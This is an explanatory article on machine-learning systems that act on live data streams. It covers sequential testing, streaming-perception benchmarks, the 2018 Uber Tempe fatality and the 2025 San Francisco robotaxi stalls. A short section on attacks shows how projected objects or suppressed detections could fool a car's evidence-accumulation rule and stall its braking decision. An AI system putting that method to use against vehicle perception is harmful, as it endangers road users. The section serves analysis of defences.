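# Machine-learning systems that decide on live data: delay, partial information and real-time manipulation

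## How deciding on a stream differs from deciding on a finished input

A machine-learning model maps an input to an output, such as a photograph to a list of the objects in it or a recording to a transcript. Most laboratory tests give the model the complete input, let it run for as long as it needs, and compare its answer with a correct one that does not change while it runs. Many models in use instead work on a stream, which is data that arrive piece by piece, so that the system must act before it has all of them. A driver-assistance system has to brake while its camera is still delivering pictures of what is in the road. A trading program quotes a price while orders keep arriving, and a chatbot filter must stop a sentence before it ends.

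Latency is the time between the arrival of an input and the system's output for it. A deadline is the time after which even a correct output is too late to be useful. An online decision is based only on the data received so far, and the system usually cannot undo it. For example, by the time a car could reverse a decision to brake hard on a fast road, it has already surprised the driver behind.

The example used throughout is a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a forward camera that delivers 30 frames a second, so a new frame arrives every 33 ms and the car covers 0.67 m between frames. If its brakes slow it by 7 m/s each second, it needs about 29 m to stop. When an object comes into view 40 m ahead, the car can travel another 11 m before it must start to brake, which takes 0.57 s, or 17 frames. All computing and waiting for better evidence must fit into those 17 frames. In case they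 do not, the system needs a fallback, such as stopping, slowing down, applying a simpler rule or asking a human.

A detector and a tracker do most of the processing between the camera and the brakes. The detector finds the objects in a single frame and puts a labeled box around each. A basic detector uses no information from earlier frames. The tracker links the boxes across frames to build a history of each object. The simplest trackers do this by matching each new box to the old box it overlaps most. The system uses the history to estimate each object's velocity and to keep tracking an object through a frame in which the detector missed it.

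### Waiting or acting

A detector may mistake a reflection or a shadow for an object in a single frame. A car that brakes at the first detection will therefore brake for many things that are not there, but waiting for more frames leaves it less distance to stop. The statistician Abraham Wald formalized this trade-off in the 1940s, and Alan Turing independently developed an equivalent method, according to *Sequential Density Ratio Estimation for Simultaneous Optimization of Speed and Accuracy* (Ebihara, Miyagawa and colleagues, 2020).

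Wald's sequential probability ratio test keeps a running total. After each frame, the system divides the probability of the detector's output if the object is real by the probability of the same output if nothing is there, then adds the logarithm of this ratio to the total. The system accepts that the object is real if the total reaches an upper threshold, dismisses the object if the total falls to a lower threshold, and otherwise waits for the next frame. The designer sets the thresholds by choosing a false-alarm rate α and a miss rate β in advance. Wald's approximate values, restated in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024), are ln((1 − β)/α) for the upper threshold and ln(β/(1 − α)) for the lower one.

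If a detector fires on 80% of the frames with a real object and on 10% of the frames without one, a hit is eight times as likely when the object is real, and it adds ln 8 = 2.08 to the total. A frame without a hit has probability 0.2 if the object is real and 0.9 if it is not, so it adds ln(0.2/0.9) = −1.50. With a false-alarm rate of 0.001 and a miss rate of 0.01, the upper threshold is 6.9 and the lower one is −4.6. Three hits in a row give 6.2, which is still below the upper threshold. A fourth raises the total to 8.3, and the car brakes after 0.13 s, having travelled 2.7 m.

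However, this detector misses a real object in one frame out of five. Four hits and one miss come to 6.81, just under the threshold, so a single miss before the decision lengthens the wait from four frames to six. The average wait over all the sequences of hits and misses that a real object can produce is also roughly six frames, or 4 m.

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other rule with error rates as low as the sequential test's needs fewer observations on average. Ebihara and colleagues consider a constant signal in Gaussian noise, where, as the error rates approach zero, the sequential test needs on average a quarter of the observations that the best fixed-length test needs. The sequential test saves observations by settling easy cases quickly, while the fixed-length test collects the same amount of data for every case.

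The price of caution is also easy to read off. Each tenfold cut in the false-alarm rate raises the upper threshold by 2.3, a little more than one hit. This matters because a car on an empty road runs the test over and over. If a test ends and restarts every five frames, the car runs about 21,600 of them an hour, and a false-alarm rate of 0.001 allows some 22 needless brakings in that hour. A rate of one in a million allows one in about 46 hours, and it takes seven hits in a row, or 4.7 m. (These figures are on the pessimistic side. The total usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it, 8.3 against 6.9 in the example, so the true false-alarm rate is lower than the designer asked for.)

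Many systems use a related but cruder test, the persistence filter, which acts only when a signal has lasted for a set time or number of frames. It is simple to build and check, but in its strictest form a single missed frame resets the count to zero, whereas the same miss would lower Wald's total by only 1.5. Designers have also accepted much longer waits than the four frames in the example. The automated test car in the 2018 Tempe crash delayed braking for a full second.

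Adding 2.08 for each hit, as above, is correct only if errors in different frames are independent once we know whether the object is real. Video does not meet this condition, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and whatever fooled the detector in one is usually still there 33 ms later. Suppose that a false box, once it has appeared, has a 90% chance of staying in the next frame. Four false hits in a row would then occur about 7% of the time, compared with 0.01% if errors were independent. If real boxes persist at about the same rate, a correct calculation would add almost nothing for the second, third and fourth hits, because they carry almost no new information.

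According to Ebihara and colleagues, Wald needed independence to guarantee that the test ends and to make the ratio easy to compute. The bounds on the error rates hold without independence if the system correctly computes the ratio for the whole sequence. They therefore train a neural network to estimate that ratio while allowing each frame to depend on a chosen number of earlier ones. On three video databases, their method was more accurate than other early classifiers while using fewer frames.

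That corrects the test for the correlations in the training footage, but it helps much less against an attacker who controls several frames. Someone who projects a picture of a pedestrian onto the road for a fifth of a second produces six frames with one common cause, and the test counts them as six separate pieces of evidence. The false-alarm rate that the designer chose doesn't predict how often this will happen, because it describes chance errors and the attack is deliberate.

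Wald's test also has no deadline, and its thresholds stay the same however long the wait has lasted. *Early Classification of Time Series. Cost-based Optimization Criterion and Algorithms* (2020) instead uses a penalty for deciding that rises with time, and it does not require the measurements to be independent. *CC-AOS* (2026) covers fixed deadlines, where the value of one more observation depends on how much time remains. The standard method works backwards from the deadline. At the seventeenth frame of the example, no further frame can help, so the system has to compare the expected harm of a needless stop with the expected harm of a collision, using whatever evidence it has. At the sixteenth, it can work out whether to wait for one more frame, given what it would do at the seventeenth, and so on back to the first. Near the deadline, the right evidence threshold for braking may be far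 below 6.9, because a collision is much worse than a needless stop. A persistence filter with a fixed length does not adjust its requirement as the deadline approaches.

### Scoring a model against a world that has moved on

A detector takes time to process each frame, and the world changes while it runs. *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) accounts for this delay with a measure called streaming accuracy. At each moment, it compares the model's latest finished output with the state of the world at that moment, regardless of which frame the output came from.

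Frame i arrives at time tᵢ, when the true state of the scene is yᵢ. The system produces outputs whenever it can, the jth at time sⱼ. For each frame, the benchmark takes the most recent output with sⱼ earlier than tᵢ and scores it against yᵢ using the task's ordinary measure. If no new output has arrived since the previous frame, the benchmark uses the old one again. Because any computation takes some time, no system can use a frame to answer for that same frame, so even a flawless detector will lose points unless it predicts how the scene will change.

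Li and colleagues applied this to street video from two American cities, recorded at 30 frames a second, with hand-drawn boxes in every frame. The test set had 24 clips and about 15,000 frames. The underlying score was average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and reports fewer that are absent. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box enough, and the score averages over several overlap thresholds. The loosest threshold requires the area shared by the two boxes to be at least half of the total area they cover. If an object has moved sideways by half its width since the camera took the frame, the shared area is only a third of the total, so a box that was perfect for the old frame counts as both a miss and a false detection.

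| Set-up in Li and colleagues' test | Time per frame | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate detector, scored offline | 700 ms | 38.0 |
| The same detector, scored on the stream | 700 ms | 6.2 |
| Fast detector | 31 ms | 6.0 |
| Mid-speed detector | 57 ms | 12.0 |
| The same, with better timing | 57 ms | 13.0 |
| The same, with tracking and forecasting added | 57 ms | 16.7 |
| Slower detector with timing, tracking and forecasting | 93 ms | 17.8 |

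The most accurate detector lost more than four fifths of its score. It takes 700 ms per frame, so its boxes describe a scene at least 21 frames old. The car in the running example has only 17 frames before it must brake, so it would get its first result too late. The fast detector keeps up with the camera but scores no better, because it reaches that speed by working on an image shrunk to a fifth of its width and height. It scored 18.1 on large objects, about twice the slow detector's 9.3, but only 0.5 on medium-sized objects and zero on small ones. Small objects in the picture are often distant ones for which the car still has time to brake. The best single detector was between the two in speed, taking nearly two frame intervals per image. This contradicts a common rule of thumb in robotics that a detector should finish each frame before the next one arrives.

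Better timing, which sometimes means leaving the processor idle until a new frame arrives, brought one more point. Suppose a detector takes 1.7 frame intervals and starts on frame 0, so it finishes at time 1.7. It could start at once on frame 1, which is by then 0.7 intervals old, and finish at 3.4. If it waits for frame 2 instead, it finishes at 3.7. Both results are ready for the check at frame 4, but the second describes a more recent scene.

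Forecasting gave the largest gain. The tracker links each object's boxes across frames, and a Kalman filter (a standard method for estimating motion from noisy measurements) uses them to estimate the object's position and velocity. The system then reports where the object should be now instead of where it was when the camera last captured it. Linking and forecasting together took less than 2 ms on an ordinary processor because they use only the boxes' coordinates, not the image. Once the system could compensate for delay, a slower and more accurate detector became the better choice, so the best set-up moved from 57 to 93 ms.

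Faster hardware closed only part of the gap. When Li and colleagues moved the most accurate detector to a faster graphics processor, its time per frame fell from 700 to 338 ms and its streaming score rose from 6.2 to 8.2. In simulation, an unlimited number of processors raised the best complete system's score from 17.8 to 20.3, still far below 38.0, because running processors in parallel lets a system start on more frames but doesn't shorten the time each frame takes.

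Detectors have since become much faster. In *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2022) started from a detector that needs about 18 ms a frame and so always finishes before the next frame arrives. Its streaming score was 31.2. The rise from 17.8 can't all be credited to speed, because Yang and colleagues trained their detector on this street footage, while Li and colleagues used theirs off the shelf. Even a detector this fast always lags by one frame, so it still gains from forecasting. Yang and colleagues gave the network the previous and current frames and trained it to output the boxes for the next one. In one comparison, this raised the score from 31.2 to 34.2 and added less than a millisecond of processing time. They reported a gain of 4.9 points for the full method.

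Sela, Gog and colleagues (2022), in *Context-Aware Streaming Perception in Dynamic Environments*, found the same pattern in tracking. On driving video from the company Waymo, the largest model they tried scored 38.9 offline and 16.2 when streaming, while a mid-sized one scored 32.1 and 26.7. They also cut the video into one-second pieces and looked for the best configuration in each. Large models did best in scenes that were hard to see and nearly still, such as cars standing at a junction in sun glare, because little moved while the models ran. Small models did best in simple scenes with fast motion, such as a turn. The best fixed configuration had an average streaming score of 25.1, and choosing the best configuration for every piece would have raised it to 31.2. Their method, which picks a configuration from features like the speed of the objects and the time of day, gave a 7.4% improvement.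 It has to base each choice on the previous second, because measuring the present one would take time.

The results above concern boxes in a flat image. Driving also requires knowing how far away things are, and three-dimensional detection is slower. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Latency-aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving*, tested camera-based 3D detectors on several processors, including the Jetson AGX Orin, a computer small enough to fit in a vehicle. StreamPETR, a strong detector, ran at 26 frames a second on a desktop graphics card, with a streaming precision of 0.391 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the Orin, it ran at 2.1 frames a second and its streaming precision was 0.299.

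Peng and colleagues trace the loss to two causes. First, these detectors use their own earlier results and were trained to do so at a regular frame rate, so they perform worse when the gaps between frames are uneven. Second, the lag can reach twice the model's running time, because a result is already one running time old when it appears and the system must rely on it until the next one is ready. At 2.1 frames a second, that is almost a second, in which the car in the example travels 19 m.

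Their remedy models motion in continuous time and predicts a path for each object along with its box, so the system can move the box along that path for as long as it uses the result. On the Orin this reached 0.353, about 80% of the offline score. A version that used special software to run over 60% faster, at 3.4 frames a second, scored 0.334. Another version kept the slow detector and simply moved each box along at its last known velocity, and it scored 0.331. For this detector, simple motion prediction therefore helped about as much as the extra speed. All these figures come from recorded drives, in which nothing reacts to the car. They measure how well a system knows where things are, but they don't show whether it would have stopped in time.

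Lags of this size also occur in complete driving software. *ADPerf* (2025) measured two open-source systems, Apollo and Autoware. In Apollo, 3D detection from the laser scanner took 116 ms on average, so it can process 8.6 of the 20 scans that arrive each second. Autoware's detection pipeline took 128 ms and dropped 6.8% of the scans. At 20 m/s, the car travels 2.3 to 2.6 m during one such computation, about as far as during the four hits of Wald's test, and the two delays add together.

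Separate figures for accuracy and latency do not show how delay affects the usefulness of a result. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) gives the example of one detector with a precision of 60.0 at 100 ms and another with 61.0 at 500 ms. The second ranks higher on accuracy, but the car in the example travels 10 m while that detector computes a result, compared with 2 m for the first. Later papers account for delay with other sensors and tasks. *Understanding Dynamic Scenes at Gigapixel Scale* (2026) defines a streaming score for tracking in very large aerial images, where processing takes seconds per frame. *Bend the Clock* (2026) uses event cameras, which report changes in brightness instead of whole pictures, and predicts detections for the moment they become available. *StreamingEval* (2026) argues for reporting latency alongside accuracy when models answer questions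 about live video.

### Wrong outputs and late outputs

Nobody in these experiments was trying to make the system fail. An integrity attack is manipulation meant to make the output wrong, such as a false pedestrian that stops the car or a real one that the detector does not report. A latency attack is manipulation meant to make the output late or require more computation, whether or not the output is right. A latency attack on a finished input would mostly be a nuisance, since the correct answer still arrives, but on a stream a correct box that arrives after the deadline is worth no more than a wrong one. Streaming accuracy scores late boxes that way.

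Latency attacks are possible because running time depends on the input. Li and colleagues noted that some detectors take longer on scenes with many objects, and that slow frames tend to follow one another because a crowded scene stays crowded. They treated these slowdowns as ordinary variation, but an attacker can cause them deliberately.

Working on a stream also makes the attacker's task harder. Someone who wants to fool a classifier with a finished photograph has the whole file, can try thousands of small alterations on a copy of the model, and sends the one that works. On a stream, the attacker, like the defender, has little time and cannot see the rest of the input. At 30 frames per second, an alteration that takes 100 ms to compute is three frames out of date by the time it is ready. The attacker cannot change frames that the system has already processed, and later frames do not exist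 yet, so an alteration that suits the present frame may be useless two frames later, or may reveal the attack.

An attacker can get around this by computing the alteration in advance. A universal perturbation is a single alteration that works on many inputs, so the attacker doesn't need to know the particular frame. The attacker can also put an object or a light into the scene and let the camera record it, which keeps the alteration synchronized with the stream without any computation. A third option is to forecast, much as the defender does.

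How much an attacker has to do depends on the rule that turns frames into a decision. An adaptive attacker, who designs the attack around a known defence, can calculate the amount. Under Wald's test with the thresholds above, four frames are enough to make the system accept a false object, and continuing longer only gives others more time to notice. To hide a real object, the attacker only has to suppress enough of the detections. Each hit adds 2.08 to the total and each miss subtracts 1.50, so the total stops rising, on average, once the detector fires on fewer than 42% of the frames instead of its usual 80%. The detector can still report the object in seven of the 17 frames before the car has to brake. If those hits are scattered among the ten misses, the total is −0.5 at the deadline and the test has not reached a decision.

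## The 2018 Tempe crash: changing classifications and a one-second delay before braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Nobody had interfered with the car's sensors, which detected her 5.6 s before the impact, when she was about 107 m away. The car was travelling at roughly 20 m/s, the same speed as in the earlier example, and could have stopped in less than half that distance. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigated the crash. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the most detailed account of why the car did not stop in time.

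The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added a laser scanner (lidar), eight radars and eleven cameras. Uber's software combined their data to detect objects, classify each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or an unknown object, and predict where it would go. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The table follows the car's log, with speeds converted from miles per hour.

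| Time before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 19.8 m/s | Vehicle (radar) | None, not in the car's way | Radar detects her and estimates her speed |
| 5.2 s | 19.9 m/s | Unknown (lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary, not in the car's way | Software treats her as a new object |
| 4.2 s | 20.0 m/s | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's way | Software discards her history |
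| 3.9 s | 20.0 m/s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 20.0 m/s | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | Software discards her history at each change |
| 2.6 s | 19.9 m/s | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's way | Software discards her history |
| 2.5 s | 19.9 m/s | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
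| 1.5 s | 19.6 m/s | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | 19.3 m/s | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane | Steering plan fails, braking suppression begins |
| 0.2 s | 18.1 m/s | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane | Suppression ends, alert sounds, software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 17.4 m/s | No new entry | No new entry | Operator takes the steering wheel |

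The car slowed slightly in the last two seconds, but only because it was approaching a junction where it was due to turn right.

### How reclassification discarded her movement

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its class. For example, it assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary, so they counted as obstacles only if they were already in the car's way. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its past positions and restarted the prediction from its current position.

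Herzberg was walking steadily across the lanes, but a single position doesn't show direction. Each time the system changed her class, it therefore treated her as stationary again until new positions came in. It then used the goal it assigned to vehicles or bicycles to predict that she would travel along the lane to the car's left. Neither the stationary prediction nor this one crossed the car's path.

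The discarded positions would have supported a much better prediction. The NTSB's measurements of the road imply that she covered the last 3 m of the turning lanes in the 1.7 s after the first detection, which is about 1.8 m/s sideways. The next lane was 4.1 m wide. At the same speed she would cross it in another 2.3 s and enter the car's lane 1.6 s before the impact, and the log has her partly in that lane at 1.5 s. A tracker that simply extended her motion in a straight line could have made this forecast 3.9 s before the impact, with the car still 74 m away. (Live detections are noisier than positions that investigators reconstruct afterwards, so the real forecast would have been less exact.)

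However, keeping the history might not have been enough. The software classified her continuously as a bicycle from 2.6 to 1.5 s before impact, long enough for her to move about 2 m sideways, and it still predicted that she would follow the left lane. The assumed goal seems to have outweighed her measured movement. Classifying her correctly would not necessarily have helped, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. To predict that such a person would cross the road, it needed a measured velocity and a classification that stayed the same. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks.

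Uber limited the car's automatic braking to 7 m/s² and let the deceleration change by at most 5 m/s² per second, so the car needed 1.4 s to reach full braking. It needed about 42 m to stop, so it had to start braking roughly 2.2 s before the impact. At that moment the software was still wrongly predicting that a bicycle would stay in the next lane.

### The second without braking

The software did not place Herzberg's predicted path fully in the car's lane until 1.2 s before the impact, by which time its plan to steer around her no longer worked. The situation now met Uber's definition of an emergency, in which preventing a collision would take a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a change in deceleration of more than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, or while the operator took control. Uber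 called this delay action suppression.

During the one-second delay, the car slowed from 19.3 to 18.1 m/s and covered about 18.7 m. It was some 22 m from the point of impact when the delay began and less than 4 m away when it ended.

Action suppression was a persistence filter at the end of the processing. Unlike Wald's sequential test, it did not count evidence already collected. When it began, the sensors had been detecting something in the road for 4.4 s, and only the object's identity and path were still uncertain.

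Uber told the investigators that it had introduced suppression because its unfinished software raised false alarms, which could cause unnecessary extreme maneuvers. Needless hard braking can lead to a rear-end collision. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB's count doesn't show how many of those 25 followed needless braking, so it is consistent with Uber's explanation but doesn't confirm it.

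The evidence is more direct for Zoox, which operates driverless taxis. *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), from the American vehicle-safety regulator NHTSA, linked hard braking by a fleet of 258 cars to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. Recall papers filed with NHTSA describe a motorcyclist who maneuvered around other traffic and came up quickly behind a Zoox car. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked harder than necessary. But needless braking is not always this dangerous. NHTSA closed its Tesla investigation because the demonstrated hazard to drivers was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

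Uber's reason for waiting for confirmation does not explain what the software did after the wait. If the danger was still there at the end of the second, the car used its maximum braking only if this would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. In Tempe, after a further second of evidence that the danger was real, the software sounded an alert and planned to brake gently.

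The rules also conflicted. Suppression began only when avoiding the collision already required harder braking than the system permitted. After a second without braking, the car was closer to the obstacle and needed to brake even harder. The condition for hard braking could therefore hardly ever be met unless the other person moved out of the way or the software revised its estimate. For a real and persistent hazard, the design left hard braking almost entirely to the operator.

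The NTSB accepted that briefly delaying braking may be technically reasonable in a system under development, because such a system will produce errors. It objected to combining the delay with the rule against braking when a crash was unavoidable, and found that the combination had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

A rough calculation from the logged speeds separates the effects of the failed path prediction and the braking rules. At 1.2 s before the impact, the car could no longer stop within its braking limits. Braking immediately, as hard as those limits allowed, would have reduced the impact speed only from 17.4 m/s to between 13 and 16 m/s, because the limits made the braking build up so slowly. If the deceleration had been allowed to rise by 20 m/s² per second, the limit that Uber later adopted, the car would have hit her at about 10 m/s, with a third of the energy. The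 car therefore could not stop in time because it had failed to predict her path, and the braking rules prevented it from hitting her at a lower speed.

### The operator and the factory brakes

Uber relied on the operator as its backup, but she was not watching the road. Records from her phone account indicate that the phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the center console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again 6 s before the impact, looked up about 1 s before it, and braked 0.7 s after it.

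The software did little to call her back. According to the NTSB, it gave no alert when suppression began, and the alert that came 0.2 s before the impact left her no time to react. (IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* has the system alerting her at the start of the suppression, which the final report contradicts.)

An attentive operator would not have needed an alert. Four days after the crash, a police officer driving slowly along the same road at night could see a colleague in similar dark clothes from 194 m away. The NTSB allowed for the curve the car was leaving when it first detected Herzberg, and estimated that an attentive driver would still have had 2 to 4 s to notice her and start to respond. It found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system.

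The NTSB also found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing risks poorly and supervising its operators too little. People are bad at watching for rare failures in a machine that usually works, and they get worse as the failures become rarer. Uber had nevertheless cut the number of people in each car from two to one about five months before the crash. It had cameras pointed at the operators but seldom reviewed the recordings. The other contributing factors the NTSB cited were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

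Volvo had also fitted the car with its own collision warning and emergency braking, but Uber disabled these whenever its software was driving. Volvo and Uber gave two reasons: their radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The warning came 2.5 s before the original time of impact and the braking 1.4 s before it. The car missed her in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 4.5 m/s in the other three. Volvo's brakes came on only 0.2 s before Uber's software had recognized the emergency. That was enough in most variations because the car didn't have to stop, only slow down enough for her to walk out of its way.

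The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo was testing its own product. The pedestrian function was also designed for speeds up to 43 mph (19.2 m/s), slightly below the car's speed at the time. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, ran a more independent test on a closed track, using the same car model and speed and a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

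### What Uber changed and what its re-run showed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with different software. The new version kept an object's past positions when its class changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian intended to cross the road outside a crosswalk. Uber shortened the one-second delay before braking in steps and then removed it. The car now braked hard even when braking could only soften an impact, and its deceleration could build up four times as fast as before.

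After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's warning and emergency braking on while its own software was driving. It moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command takes priority. It also put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds.

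Removing a filter against false alarms should produce more of them, but Uber reported no increase in needless hard braking. However, the new tests took place on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph (11 m/s). At that speed, a car braking at 7 m/s² can stop in about 9 m, compared with 29 m at 20 m/s, so it can wait longer for evidence before it brakes. Uber had also changed much of the other software. Its report doesn't show how often the new system would have braked needlessly at the speeds used in Tempe.

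At the investigators' request, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a September 2018 version of the software to see how the changes would have affected the crash. The new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian when she was 88 m away, 4.5 s before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross in front of the car. It began braking more than 4 s before the impact, which Uber said would have prevented the crash.

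NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, says this version included other changes besides those to path prediction and braking, so the re-run cannot show how much each change contributed. The re-run also didn't test how the car would behave if the classification kept changing or if the software detected the danger late, because the new software recognized Herzberg early and had over 4 s to brake. Uber had developed the new version after studying the crash, so success on this one recording is weak evidence of how the software would respond to other pedestrians.

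### The same trade-off in later investigations

Ford's BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed on highways while the driver watches the road, suppresses some braking more permanently. According to Jacobs, in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes*, its cruise control stops responding to stationary objects above 62 mph (28 m/s) so that it will not brake for bridges and roadside signs. The separate emergency braking system then has to brake for stationary cars.

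The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes from early 2024 in which Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at 32 to 33 m/s, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. The investigators concluded that a stationary vehicle, at night and at that speed, was probably beyond what the cars' collision-avoidance systems could handle. As in Tempe, they put only part of the blame on the software. Both drivers had relied too much on the automation. One was distracted by the car's own screen, and the other was impaired, speeding and probably using a phone.

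Zoox has had to correct both needless braking and errors in predicting another vehicle's path. In March 2025 it filed the recall for needless braking, having already updated the software. On 8 April one of its cars collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas, and in May the company recalled 270 vehicles because the software could mispredict the path of a vehicle that slowly approached from the side and stopped, so the Zoox car might not be able to avoid a crash (Shepardson, 2025). The faults may be unrelated, but a test that counted only needless braking would have missed the second one.

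## The 2025 San Francisco blackout: robotaxis waiting for human confirmation

Uber's test car had a human backup behind the wheel, but Waymo's taxis have nobody in the driver's seat. They get help over a mobile connection from remote staff who serve the whole fleet. A car that is unsure can send a request and wait for the answer. During the San Francisco blackout on 20 December 2025, so many cars needed help that the answers came late, and cars stood in junctions while they waited.

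A fire at a substation that day cut power to about a third of the city, and traffic signals went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but occasionally ask a human to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The outage caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the backlog delayed the answers and added to the congestion. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for robotaxi services, Waymo said that a car waits until a remote agent has dealt with its request. It also said that 829 of its cars were in the blacked-out area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

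SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times, and that the cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage. It also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably the number of stops, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, puts the number of stops lasting two minutes or more at almost 1,600. Waymo told the state commission that its cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo's lawyer called the number of stalled cars a trade secret, according to SFist's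 *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026).

City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo response during storms topic of San Francisco hearing*. Waymo blamed the slow hotline on the same surge in requests, so the line for reporting a blocked road failed at the same time as the system for clearing it. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive about individual cars, starting at 5:46 pm with one that was blocking a fire truck, according to messages reproduced in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo paused its service at 6 pm and told its cars to pull over.

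### Explanations for the backlog

Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that it has about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for its entire fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. At the time of the blackout, it had more than 2,500 cars, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail, which works out to about 36 cars for each remote worker on duty.

The average load from the dark signals was low for a staff of 70. If all 7,000 crossings took place in the six hours before the pause and each needed a confirmation, about 19 requests arrived per minute. Seventy people can keep up with that if each request takes less than 3.6 minutes. The requests must therefore have come in bursts or taken several minutes each, or something other than the number of staff delayed the answers. This estimate is rough because the 7,000 excludes cars that sent a request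 but did not get across, and the same staff also handled other cities. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of operators to cars or how long its cars had blocked traffic, so outsiders cannot determine what caused the delays.

Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a comment for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, lists several possible explanations. If the outage had taken down the mobile networks, the cars could not have received any help. CBS News reported that 5G service did fail and that cars lost contact. That is compatible with Waymo's explanation, because a poor connection makes each request take longer. The cars may also have rejected the remote staff's proposals. Or Waymo may have managed the queue badly, which Smith says can cause delays that grow much longer than a staff shortage would produce. He was struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis.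 To clear such a jam, the staff have to free particular cars first, and a system that treats each car separately cannot identify which ones.

Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" (Mexico Business News, *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*). Robotaxi software often stops a car when it is uncertain, and here more cars stopped than the company could handle. Koopman wants regulators to demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, wants federal rules for remote operations, including backup staff for catastrophes.

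William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, thinks the cars should have asked for confirmation less often, and that the jams could have been resolved if the cars had been free to drive on without it. The 7,000 crossings give his view some support, but they don't show how often a human answer kept a car from making a mistake.

### Why the fallback fails when every car needs it

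Stopping to ask an operator is a reasonable fallback for one car, because the answer usually comes promptly and the car blocks a lane only briefly. One operator can serve many cars because they rarely need help at the same moment. Their problems, such as a badly parked truck or a confusing detour, are usually unrelated. A blackout gives many cars the same problem at once, so their requests are no longer independent, just as the frames in Wald's test are no longer independent when they all show a projected pedestrian.

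In a hypothetical control room, 40 operators who each need 30 seconds per request can clear 80 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, 60 requests arrive each minute and almost none have to wait. If the traffic signals fail and requests rise to 100 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After four minutes, the backlog is 80 requests and a new request waits one minute. After half an hour, the backlog is 600 and the wait is 7.5 minutes.

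The operators still clear 80 requests a minute, but they now answer every one late because they work through the queue in order of arrival. If requests fall back to 60 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only 20 a minute, so the delays continue for another half hour. Ten more operators would have prevented the backlog, as would a fifth fewer requests from the cars.

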